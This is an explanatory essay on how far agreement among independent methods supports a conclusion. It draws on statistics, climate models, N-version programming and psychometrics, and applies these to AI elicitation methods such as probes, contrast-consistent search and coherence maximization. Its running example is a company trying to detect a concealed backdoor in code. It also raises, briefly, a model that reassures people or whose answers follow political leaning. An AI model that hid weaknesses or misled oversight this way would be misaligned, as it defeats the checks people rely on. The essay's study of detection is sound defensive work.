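|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
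| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. If the clues were conditionally independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and together they would raise the probability to 0.69. But suspects from La Jolla are half as likely as the others to have both features, so the combined ratio is actually 0.5, and the two clues together lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.33.

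In another example, either of two drugs improves a patient's chances of survival, but together they form a lethal toxin. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving the other. Each report alone raises the probability that the patient will survive, but the two together greatly lower it.

One could object that the drugs' interaction means the reports were not ontically independent after all. Stegenga and Menon reply that this makes independence depend on the hypothesis in question, which is already true of conditional independence but not of independence as usually described, in terms of different equipment and theories. They admit that both cases are contrived and do not claim that such reversals are common in science.

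A more ordinary danger is that several methods share a step. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of pneumonia bacterium into another. They studied the substance's chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption, molecular weight, movement in an electric field, and reactions to enzymes that break down DNA and to enzymes that break down protein and RNA. But they had isolated and purified the substance in the same way for all six tests. Critics pointed out that it could have contained up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and that this protein might be causing the transformation. The six tests did share this weakness, although biologists later accepted the conclusion.

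A shared assumption does not weaken the evidence from agreement if the assumption is almost certainly true. Two microscopes can both depend on the well-established theory of light waves, and their agreement still counts as evidence. This corresponds to the case in the shared-flaw example where the probability of the flaw is close to zero.

Stegenga and Menon's conditions for the multiplication rule are hard to check. An experimenter has to know that each result supports the claim, and that the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. The company knows that a probe reads a model's activations while a debate produces text, but it cannot infer from this how often the two methods make the same mistake. It would need to test both on cases with known answers, as researchers do when they measure how often released AI models share errors.

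Even when the conditions hold, the rule guarantees only some increase in support. Two independent results with ratios of 1.1 each have a joint ratio of 1.21, which gives little reason to believe in a new kind of particle. Stegenga and Menon therefore think that arguing from agreement to the reality of atoms or other unseen things requires more than probabilistic independence. Jonah Schupbach, who has his own account of robustness, agrees.

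### Choosing an answer by vote

An investigator may have to choose an answer without knowing which method to trust. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had this problem in the 1890s when he estimated the incomes of black households in Philadelphia's Seventh Ward. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) describes how he combined four doubtful sources. He asked families what they earned, looked up average earnings for their occupations, asked how much working time they had lost, and judged their circumstances from evidence such as rent and the appearance of the home. He based each estimate on at least three of the four, usually giving most weight to the family's own figure.

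Heesen and colleagues model this as a vote. Each method gives one of several possible answers, and the investigator adopts the most common one, breaking ties at random. They compare this investigator with a purist, who always follows one method.

In their simplest example, three methods choose among four income brackets. Each method independently has a 1/3 chance of picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. The purist is right 27 times in 81, and the voter 29 times. The voter's advantage is small, but it grows with the number of methods, and with enough of them the voter is almost certain to be right.

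Voting can help even if most of the methods are worthless. Heesen and colleagues imagine one perfect method and two that guess at random among the four brackets. Anyone who knew which method was perfect should follow it. A purist who had to pick a method at random would be right half the time, while the voter would be right 9 times in 16. If the good method is right only a third of the time and the others still guess, the voter would be right 41 times in 144 and the purist 40 times in 144.

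A vote produces an answer even when the methods disagree, which addresses part of Stegenga's complaint about conflicting evidence. The argument for voting is also a reply to purists who think that bad methods can only contaminate good ones. But it holds only if the investigator does not know which method is best and the methods err independently.

Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work, but a small change to their example shows how much these errors matter. In the original example, voting does slightly better than picking a method at random. If the two guessing methods always make the same guess, however, they outvote the perfect method whenever they are wrong. The voter is then right only a quarter of the time, while the purist who picks a method at random is still right half the time.

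If instead a flaw shared by all the methods created a 0.2 chance that they all picked the same wrong answer, voters and purists would both be wrong whenever that happened. Voting would keep its advantage in the remaining cases, but no number of methods could make the voter right more than 80% of the time. The company could therefore be right to combine its five methods even if their answer didn't deserve much trust.

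Heesen and colleagues suggest that methods which almost always give the same answer should count as one. In the example with the identical guesses, this leaves one perfect method and one guess, and the voter is right five times in eight, as often as the purist who picks between the two. But two excellent methods would also almost always agree, because both would usually be right. The investigator has to look at the answers methods give when they are wrong to tell two excellent methods from two copies of the same guess.

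## Agreement among models that share assumptions

Investigators can rarely show that their methods are conditionally independent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that they often don't need to. He says a further method helps when it would probably have given a different result if some rival explanation of the earlier agreement were true. The method can resemble the earlier ones in nearly every other way.

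### Removing rival explanations one at a time

Schupbach's main example is Brownian movement, which Robert Brown first noticed in pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella*. Brown ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected that the pollen's unusual size and cylindrical shape were responsible. He and later experimenters tested this and other explanations by changing the experiment:

| Change to the experiment | Rival explanation it removed |
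|---|---|
| Pollen from other plants, with particles of other shapes | The size and shape of *Clarkia* pollen |
| Other organic material | A sexual drive in pollen |
| Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx | A vital force in living matter |
| Other liquids, containers and lighting | A peculiarity of the water, the container or the light |

The particles kept moving every time. Watching more *Clarkia* pollen would not have ruled out any of these rival explanations, because they all predicted that it would move.

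Many of these experiments shared most of their equipment and procedure, so a fault in one was a reason to suspect the others. They were not conditionally independent either. If a vital force had been moving the particles, movement in one kind of pollen would have made movement in another more likely. Perrin still cited them as different pieces of evidence, and Schupbach thinks he was right.

Schupbach also states the account in terms of probability. Let E be the earlier agreement, H the favoured explanation, H′ a rival and R the new result. Both H and H′ must explain E, but R must be almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. If H and H′ cannot both be true, and C covers every other possibility, then observing R gives

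P(H | E and R) ≈ P(H | E) / [P(H | E) + P(C | E) × P(R | C and E)]

Suppose that after the pollen experiments someone gives molecules a probability of 0.3, a vital force 0.5 and all other explanations 0.2. Seeing powdered minerals move then rules out the vital force. If the other explanations also predict this movement, the probability of molecules rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the vital force had started at only 0.05, and the other explanations at 0.65, the same observation would raise the probability of molecules only to 0.32. The benefit of a new method therefore depends on how plausible the rival was before the method ruled it out.

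This is easier to achieve than one of Mayo's severe tests, because each new method has to rule out only one rival explanation. But it doesn't affect the explanations that nobody has thought of, whose combined probability stays at 0.4 in the first calculation. For the company with the suspect program, one obvious rival explanation is the model's habit of reassuring people. A debate between two copies of the model rules this out only if the habit would probably not have persisted through the debate.

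### Models that are all partly false

Schupbach thinks his account also applies to scientific models, such as the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, they change over time according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is how efficiently predators turn food into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, but their averages are the values at which neither population changes, V = m/(ab) for the prey and P = r/a for the predators.

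A poison that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it increases the average number of prey and reduces the average number of predators. For example, if r is 1, a is 0.1, b is 0.2 and m is 0.5, the averages are 25 prey and 10 predators. A poison that lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7 changes the averages to 35 prey and 8 predators. The Volterra principle is the claim that real predators and prey respond this way, other things being equal.

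The model assumes that prey cannot hide and that predators never get full, so a critic could blame the result on either assumption. If a biologist builds a second model in which prey can hide and gets the same result, Schupbach would say the biologist has ruled out one of the critic's explanations.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended this practice in 2010 by appealing to independence. They separated a model's core assumptions, which describe the cause of interest, from its tractability assumptions, which modellers add only to make the mathematics manageable. Like Levins, they thought that agreement among models with a common core makes it more likely that the core produces the result. They took this to require that, if the result is correct, deriving it from one model does not change the probability of deriving it from another.

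Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that models cannot meet this condition. If a biologist knows only that a result is true of a real population, and then derives it from one model, she has a new reason to expect it from any other model with the same core. Harris also tries a weaker condition, which assumes that the core causes the result. But most models also share tractability assumptions, so deriving the result from one is still a reason to expect it from another. Harris allows a possible exception for models built in entirely different ways, such as a computer simulation that follows individual animals instead of whole populations.

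Harris also rejects the comparison with measuring instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight can explain the agreement because it causes the readings. But a wild population does not cause the results of a model's equations. The truth of the result would explain the models' agreement only if the models represented the population well enough, and modellers need separate grounds for believing that they do.

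A later reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that the independence condition fails and that agreement among models does not show that their result is true. It argues that agreement can still justify a small increase in confidence. If a result follows from the core with assumption A₁ and also with A₂ instead, then A₁ is not necessary for the result. This is informative to anyone who suspected that the result depended on A₁, even though the models are not independent.

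High confidence requires that every assumption in the family of models be either true or shown to be unnecessary. Two assumptions that look different may also have a part in common. In economics, for example, one model may represent transport costs as a fraction of the goods lost on the journey, while another makes costs rise linearly with distance. Switching between them cannot test the assumption that costs rise with distance, because both contain it.

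The reply is convincing about small increases in confidence, but it doesn't account for cases where two false assumptions each produce a result that the true assumption would not. A predator's catch might rise with the number of prey along a straight line in one model and a curve in another. Both models might support the Volterra principle while the real relationship does not. The result would then depend on using one of the two false assumptions, even though neither one in particular is necessary.

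### Climate models and their ancestry

These difficulties are greater for global climate models, which contain far more assumptions. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds strongly affect how much heat the Earth gains and loses, but the cells are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across, too large to represent individual clouds. Modellers therefore estimate the clouds' overall effect from conditions in the whole cell, a technique called parameterization. They are unsure which equations to use and what numbers to put in them.

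Climate scientists often treat agreement among climate models as a reason for confidence. Schupbach mentions a rough survey of six leading journals that found 118 articles doing so since 1990. But all the models use the same basic physics of fluids and heat, and many share computer code because research centres borrow and adapt each other's components. Sharing well-established physics does little harm, but models that share an uncertain treatment of clouds can all have the same error.

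In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same institution often gave similar results, and so did models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmospheric component. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared 24 models with the observed climate of the twentieth century and found that the models' errors were similar too, so their agreement did not come only from accuracy. They estimated that the 24 models were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

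In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues used published descriptions to reconstruct the code ancestry of 167 climate models, which they sorted into 12 main families. They proposed giving less weight to models with many close relatives. For example, if nine models in a group of twelve descend from one ancestor and the other three are unrelated to them or to each other, the nine get 75% of the weight when every model counts equally and 25% when every family does.

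Shared ancestry is only a rough guide to how much to discount agreement between models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that two models that are alike in most respects but treat clouds differently may cover more of the important uncertainty than two that differ only in minor ways. Giving model families equal weight also cannot correct an error they all share. Shared errors are a bigger problem for estimates of how much the Earth will warm than for the conclusion that greenhouse gases warm it, which basic physics and observations also support.

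### Can a second cloud scheme remove a rival?

The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses Schupbach's account to explain when agreement among climate models should count as evidence. His example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model's estimate is above 2 °C. The result might come from the large size of the model's grid cells, so a modeller halves their size, then halves it again, and checks whether the result changes. It might also come from the way the model represents clouds, so the modeller tries a different cloud scheme.

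Ryan O'Loughlin objects that real climate models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them seldom tests one explanation at a time. Harris argues that even Winsberg's simple cloud example fails, because real climate sensitivity cannot by itself explain what two computer models calculate. The favoured explanation must also include the claim that both models are good enough to detect, without relying on luck, whether climate sensitivity is above 2 °C.

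The two cloud schemes contradict each other, which Harris thinks creates a dilemma. If the difference between them matters, at most one model can be good enough, so the favoured explanation is false. If it does not matter, both models were bound to give the same result, so no rival explanation could have predicted disagreement. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account fails even for a modeller who does not know which is the case, because it fails either way.

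That conclusion is doubtful. A modeller may be unsure whether both models are good enough and the difference between them doesn't matter, or whether the first cloud scheme produced the result by itself. The second model would agree if the difference doesn't matter, and would probably disagree if the first scheme was responsible. If it does agree, the modeller can largely rule out the first scheme as the cause, which is what Schupbach requires. The modeller still can't rule out an error common to both schemes.

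Harris suggests that agreement might instead help by making it more likely that at least one of the models is good enough. She compares this to a detective questioning ten people, exactly one of whom witnessed a murder. If the first five name the same suspect, there is at least an even chance that the witness is among them. If all ten do, the witness must be among them. But the detective knows that one of the ten is a witness. Climate scientists have no similar guarantee that one of their models is good enough, and adding models closely related to the existing ones does little to make it likely.

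### Hudson's two kinds of convergence argument

Robert Hudson, who denies that agreement was useful evidence for Perrin, has extended his criticism to agreement in general. In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026), he divides arguments from agreement into those that rely on conditional independence and those that rely on Levins's "intersection of independent lies", and he rejects both.

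He thinks conditional independence is too easy to achieve. If a claim is true, he argues, repeating an experiment the next day counts as a conditionally independent test, because the earlier result doesn't affect whether the repeat detects the truth. A scientist could then raise a claim's probability almost as high as the evidence allows by repeating one mediocre experiment, without looking for a better one.

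But repeated experiments are often not conditionally independent, as in Claveau's model of biased sources. If a scale reads ten pounds too high today, it will probably do so tomorrow too, whatever the person weighs. Hudson's example is a good reason not to assume conditional independence, but it does not show that genuine independence is worthless.

Hudson objects to Levins's idea that truth is the intersection of "independent lies". He imagines three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus's arguments weak, and the third has read Ptolemy. Their reasons differ, but their shared belief is false. The objection is weak because Levins's models share an assumption and lead to a further result, while Hudson's three people share only the conclusion.

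Hudson adapts an example from Salmon in which ten witnesses report the same six characters on a cab's number plate. With 36 possible letters and digits in each place, two people guessing at random would match only about once in 2.2 billion attempts, so the agreement is not luck. But the driver may have fitted a trick plate that displays false characters, in which case all ten witnesses would agree on the wrong number and an eleventh would not help. On Schupbach's account, an investigator should look for a method that would work even if the plate were false, such as checking the serial number on the engine.

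Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, had already answered part of this criticism. They accept that a shared mistake can explain agreement, and they treat triangulation as a fallible way to reduce error, so examples of failure do not show that it is useless. They point out that methods can be independent for one question and not for another. For example, a brain scan that tracks oxygen in the blood and one that tracks currents between nerve cells may be fairly independent tests of whether a brain area is active, but not of what that area does, because both depend on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located.

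Hudson would rather use different methods to discover different properties of a thing and see whether they fit together. A sweet taste, white flesh and a crunchy texture suggest an apple. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter likewise made it harder to believe that everything goes round the Earth. This is good advice, and it resembles Whewell's consilience. But Hudson also concludes that there is no advantage in using different methods to reach the same result, which is too strong. Physicists discovered the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge by measuring the same quantity with X-rays.

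## Testing whether methods fail independently

Pennell and Reichler could measure how far climate models shared their errors because they could compare the models with the observed climate. Software engineers have measured shared errors under better control by having many people write the same program and checking every output against a trusted answer. Psychologists often have no trusted answer, so they look for shared errors in the pattern of correlations between their measurements.

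### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A backup copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, so it can't protect against them the way a spare pump protects against wear. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs all of them on the same input, and the majority decides the output. By the mid-1980s two separately written programs were controlling the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish railways used another pair around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

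If two versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work apart, so they tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program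 so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases. They compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases, and the average was 702 failures per program.

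If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together less than once, but they did so 704 times. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

For the statistical test, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, from the results. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). They added the probability that exactly one program fails and subtracted the total from 1, which left P, the probability that two or more fail. With n cases and K observed joint failures, the test statistic is

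z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Anything above 2.33 would have led them to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. They got 100.51.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared training was not the main reason the programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 cases and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same cases, but both failed on 325.

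Some students made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot about 180°. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students made another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but it made programs fail together only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed together because of faults that had no obvious connection and were in unrelated parts of the code. Someone who only looked for shared mistakes in the programs could therefore have overestimated or underestimated how often they would fail together.

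### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics said that the students had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had given a different result. Its six programs, each in a different language, contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

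Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had never tested for independence. They pointed out that their own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so programs written from it had less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a replication. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics analysed 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had followed a method close to UCLA's, and according to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The complaint that the programs were small and written by students still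 stands, but it applies to the UCLA experiments as well.

Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that a vote among three of the programs, chosen at random, would fail about 37 times in a million, roughly 19 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once in a million. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions were useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the improvement is only an average, and that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

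N-version programming was expensive, so people mostly used it for safety-critical systems. Language models now write programs cheaply enough that people have begun experimenting with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though language models also make correlated errors.

### Why separate work leads to joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are hard for programs to handle. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives a mechanical analogy. If an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type and one fails to start, an engineer should worry more about the other, because the failure suggests that conditions are hard on pumps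 of that type.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs people might write to the specification that would fail on it. Two programs picked independently from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Writing E for the average over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

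The second step follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. (E[θ])² is what an engineer would get by multiplying the two failure rates. The true figure is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Dividing by E[θ] gives the probability that the second program fails when the first has failed:

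P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

The same reasoning applies to the company's search for concealed weaknesses. Suppose that 90% of weaknesses are easy to find and 10% are well hidden. Several people separately build detectors using the same general approach, and each detector misses 1% of the easy weaknesses and 41% of the hidden ones. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41, or 5%. If the detectors failed independently, two of them would both miss 0.25% of weaknesses. Instead, they both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%. The difference, 1.44%, is the variance of the miss rate across weaknesses. Once one detector has missed a weakness, the chance that another misses it too rises from 5% to 34%.

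Even if these detectors share no faulty part, their misses are not independent, given that a weakness is present. Some weaknesses are better hidden than others, so a miss by one detector is evidence that the weakness is well hidden, which makes a miss by the others more likely.

Difficulty also limits what a majority vote can do. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it with probability 0.65, and larger votes fail even more often. Such inputs may be rare, but voting can help less than independence would predict even without them. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example with no such inputs, in which programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

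### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each way of working, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

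Suppose the company's second detector uses a different approach. It also misses 1% of the weaknesses that are easy for it and 41% of the 10% that are hard for it, but these may be different weaknesses:

| Share of A's hard weaknesses that are also hard for B | Both detectors miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69% | +1.44% |
| Half | 0.89% | +0.64% |
| A tenth | 0.25% | 0 |
| None | 0.09% | −0.16% |

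Both detectors miss 5% of weaknesses in every row, so the company could not tell from their separate accuracy which row applied. The row for a tenth matches independence because two unrelated sets, each containing 10% of the weaknesses, would on average share a tenth of their members.

Using a different approach does not always help. If B missed 40% of all weaknesses, regardless of how well hidden they were, its errors would be independent of A's, but 2% of weaknesses would get past both detectors. The company would do better with two detectors of type A. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also warn that using different approaches can increase the failure rate of a majority vote among three programs, even if all the approaches are equally reliable.

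It is unclear how often negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's experimental results and a negative one from an experiment on deliberately planted errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the second experiment rather contrived, and say that nobody building a real system could currently justify assuming a negative correlation.

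The alternative is to measure joint failures directly, but this takes many cases if failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. Even to be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, an engineer would need to see about 4,600 inputs in a row without a failure. By the same calculation, if the company planted 100 weaknesses and its methods together caught all of them, it could be 99% confident only that fewer than about 4.5% of such weaknesses would escape every method.

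If real attackers hide a larger share of their weaknesses well than the company did, E[θ] and Var(θ) both change, and the methods may miss the same weaknesses far more often than they did in the test.

### Agreement on one trait and separation from others

Psychologists can't give a person a known amount of honesty and check whether a questionnaire detects it. They may have only several imperfect measurements, which can agree because they all respond to something other than honesty. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, proposes a way to check for this. An investigator measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlation between every pair of measurements.

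For example, a supervisor and a colleague might both rate a group of employees for honesty and intelligence. If their honesty ratings correlate, those ratings have what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. But both raters may give high marks to people they like. In that case the supervisor's honesty ratings will also correlate with the colleague's intelligence ratings, and perhaps more strongly with the supervisor's own intelligence ratings. Campbell and Fiske therefore also required discriminant validity, which means that a measure of one trait must not correlate too highly with measures of traits that are supposed to be different.

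They set out four conditions:

- Different methods should agree substantially about the same trait.
- That agreement should be stronger than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also be stronger than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in roughly the same pattern whichever methods the investigator uses.

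The same check could help with an elicitation method that follows political leaning instead of truth, as some have done in experiments. Suppose a researcher collects several hundred statements and scores each one for truth and for how left-wing it is. One method fits a separate probe for each trait. The other asks the model about each trait in many wordings and counts the replies. All the figures in this matrix are invented, and those in brackets are the correlations between a measurement and a repeat of itself:

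| | Truth, by probe | Leaning, by probe | Truth, by questions | Leaning, by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, by probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Leaning, by probe | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Truth, by questions | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.85) | |
| Leaning, by questions | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

A researcher who measured only truth would see the 0.60 correlation between the two methods but miss that the truth probe correlates more strongly with political leaning, at 0.75 when a probe measures leaning and 0.65 when questions do. The two truth scores may agree mainly because both follow politics. The 0.60 would be much better evidence that the methods measure truth if all four correlations between truth and leaning were below 0.2.

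The first matrix doesn't prove that the methods are faulty, because accurate methods would produce similar correlations if most of the true statements in the collection were left-wing. The researcher could prevent this by choosing equal numbers of true and false statements from each side, but would need to know which statements were true, and could then more simply check the methods' accuracy directly. On questions that nobody can answer, a high correlation with political leaning is a reason to investigate further.

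A good matrix also offers limited reassurance, because it covers only the traits somebody thought to measure. The company could score programs for tidiness as well as safety to find out whether its methods mistake neat code for safe code. But it would not learn whether they confuse safety with some other property it had not scored.

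## AI elicitation methods and the assumptions they share

Several of the company's elicitation methods look different but use the same inputs or depend on the same unproven assumption, so their design suggests which confusions to look for.

One yes-or-no question can show how each method works. The company's program consists of many functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. An attacker has altered the function that checks passwords so that it also accepts a secret password. The question is "Does this function contain a concealed weakness?" The right answer is yes, but nobody at the company knows it. The probabilities in the examples below are invented.

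### Asking the model

A language model predicts how a text will continue. In direct questioning, the company gives the model the function's code and the question, then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Canavan and colleagues calculate a score by subtracting the logarithm of the "No" probability from the logarithm of the "Yes" probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "No" has 0.6, the score is ln 0.2 − ln 0.6, or −1.1, and the method returns no.

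Nothing in this procedure selects for truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions.

Few-shot questioning puts several other functions, each with its answer, before the question, and the model continues the pattern. The examples help define what the company is asking. But if the company can label only functions that are easy to check, the pattern may be "contains an obvious mistake", and the password function has no obvious mistake.

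A bootstrapped version needs no labels. The model answers the question for many functions, and the company uses those answers as the examples in a new round of questions, repeating the process several times. The answers converge on a common pattern, which may or may not be the truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a case in which bootstrapping led the model to treat every politically liberal answer as correct.

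The company can also check the model's answers to related questions against each other. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 that the function contains a concealed weakness and 0.4 that it contains none. These should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong. But a model that consistently mistakes the function for a safe one might give 0.1 and 0.9, which pass the check, and it might also give the same wrong answer to a hundred different wordings of the question.

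### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues turned consistency into a way of finding an answer inside the model. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on many questions without using their correct answers:

- The company writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts must be true.
- It runs both texts through the model and records the activations.
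- It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
- It trains a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true.

Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

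[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is near zero. If the probe gives the password function p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8, each term is 0.01 and the loss is 0.02. Giving 0.5 for both would produce a loss of 0.25. To get an answer, the company averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.15, so CCS returns no.

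Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) proved that any feature dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe might give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every function longer than fifty lines, and the reverse for every other function. Both terms are then zero, although the probe measures length.

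The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that they can be simple. The probe that training finds depends on details such as the prompt and on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore see no theoretical reason to expect that probe to detect truth.

Whether a competent reviewer would report a weakness is a more worrying feature than length. It has a yes-or-no answer for every function, obeys the rules of negation, and matches the truth whenever reviewers are right. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

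CCS also does not determine which of the probe's two groups of answers means "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored their test results both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They suggest that combinations of statements could identify the "Yes" group without labels, but the company's simplest solution would be to try the probe on a few functions with known answers.

### Principal-component probes

Principal-component analysis finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. The company can apply it to the same adjusted activations that CCS uses. For each question, the company subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations to get a difference d. It then finds the direction u, of length 1, that maximises the sum of (u · d)² over all the questions. The score for the password function is u · d, and its sign gives the answer once the company knows which sign means "Yes".

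This method assumes that truth causes more variation than anything else once the last word's effect is removed, and it has no rule about truth itself. Suppose every d is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of size 1 that depends on the truth and one of size 2 that depends on the function's length. If truth and length are unrelated, the average squared variation is 1 in the truth direction and 4 in the length direction, so the method returns the length direction.

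*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods make similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency rule in CCS contributes little.

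### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of answers that make one another predictable. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a set of answers D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The model assigns a probability to each question's current answer, given all the other questions and their current answers, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions between answers, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

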